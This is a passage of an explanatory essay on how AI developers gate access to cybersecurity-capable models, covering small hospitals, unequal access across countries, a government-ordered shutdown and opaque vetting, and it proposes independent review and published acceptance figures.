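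A small hospital without security staff may never apply for access. It could instead hire an approved specialist, because OpenAI lets users test systems with the owner's explicit permission, but it would have to find and pay that specialist.

OpenAI replies that objective criteria and identity checks can open access to legitimate users of every size, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, which help with the price but not the shortage of staff.

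Developers can also give defenders a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes for a person to review. OpenAI told reporters that it was using a significant amount of its computing capacity to find and patch flaws in open-source software for free. Everyone who installs those fixes benefits, including organisations that would never apply for trusted access. This approach works well for widely used software, but it does not fix problems particular to one organisation, such as a hospital's badly configured network.

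Access is also unequal between countries. Daybreak is not available in every region, and defenders outside the United States could not use Mythos 5.1 when it launched. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more American and international partners as quickly as possible, so the decision rests partly with that government. tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June after an order from the US government, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. A hospital abroad that depended on either model would have lost access, and its own government would have had no say.

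Critics can also object to developers deciding whom to trust. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, which gives the company a reason to favour large customers. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. But if it rejects an individual after verification, its support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it.

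Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a detailed explanation would help a fraudster pass next time. But an independent reviewer could see the reasons without publishing them, and could overturn mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic could also publish how many applicants they accept and reject, by country and size of organisation. These figures would help show whether small defenders are being rejected, in which case the criteria need to change, or are not applying, in which case looser criteria would not help much and the developers would have to seek them out.
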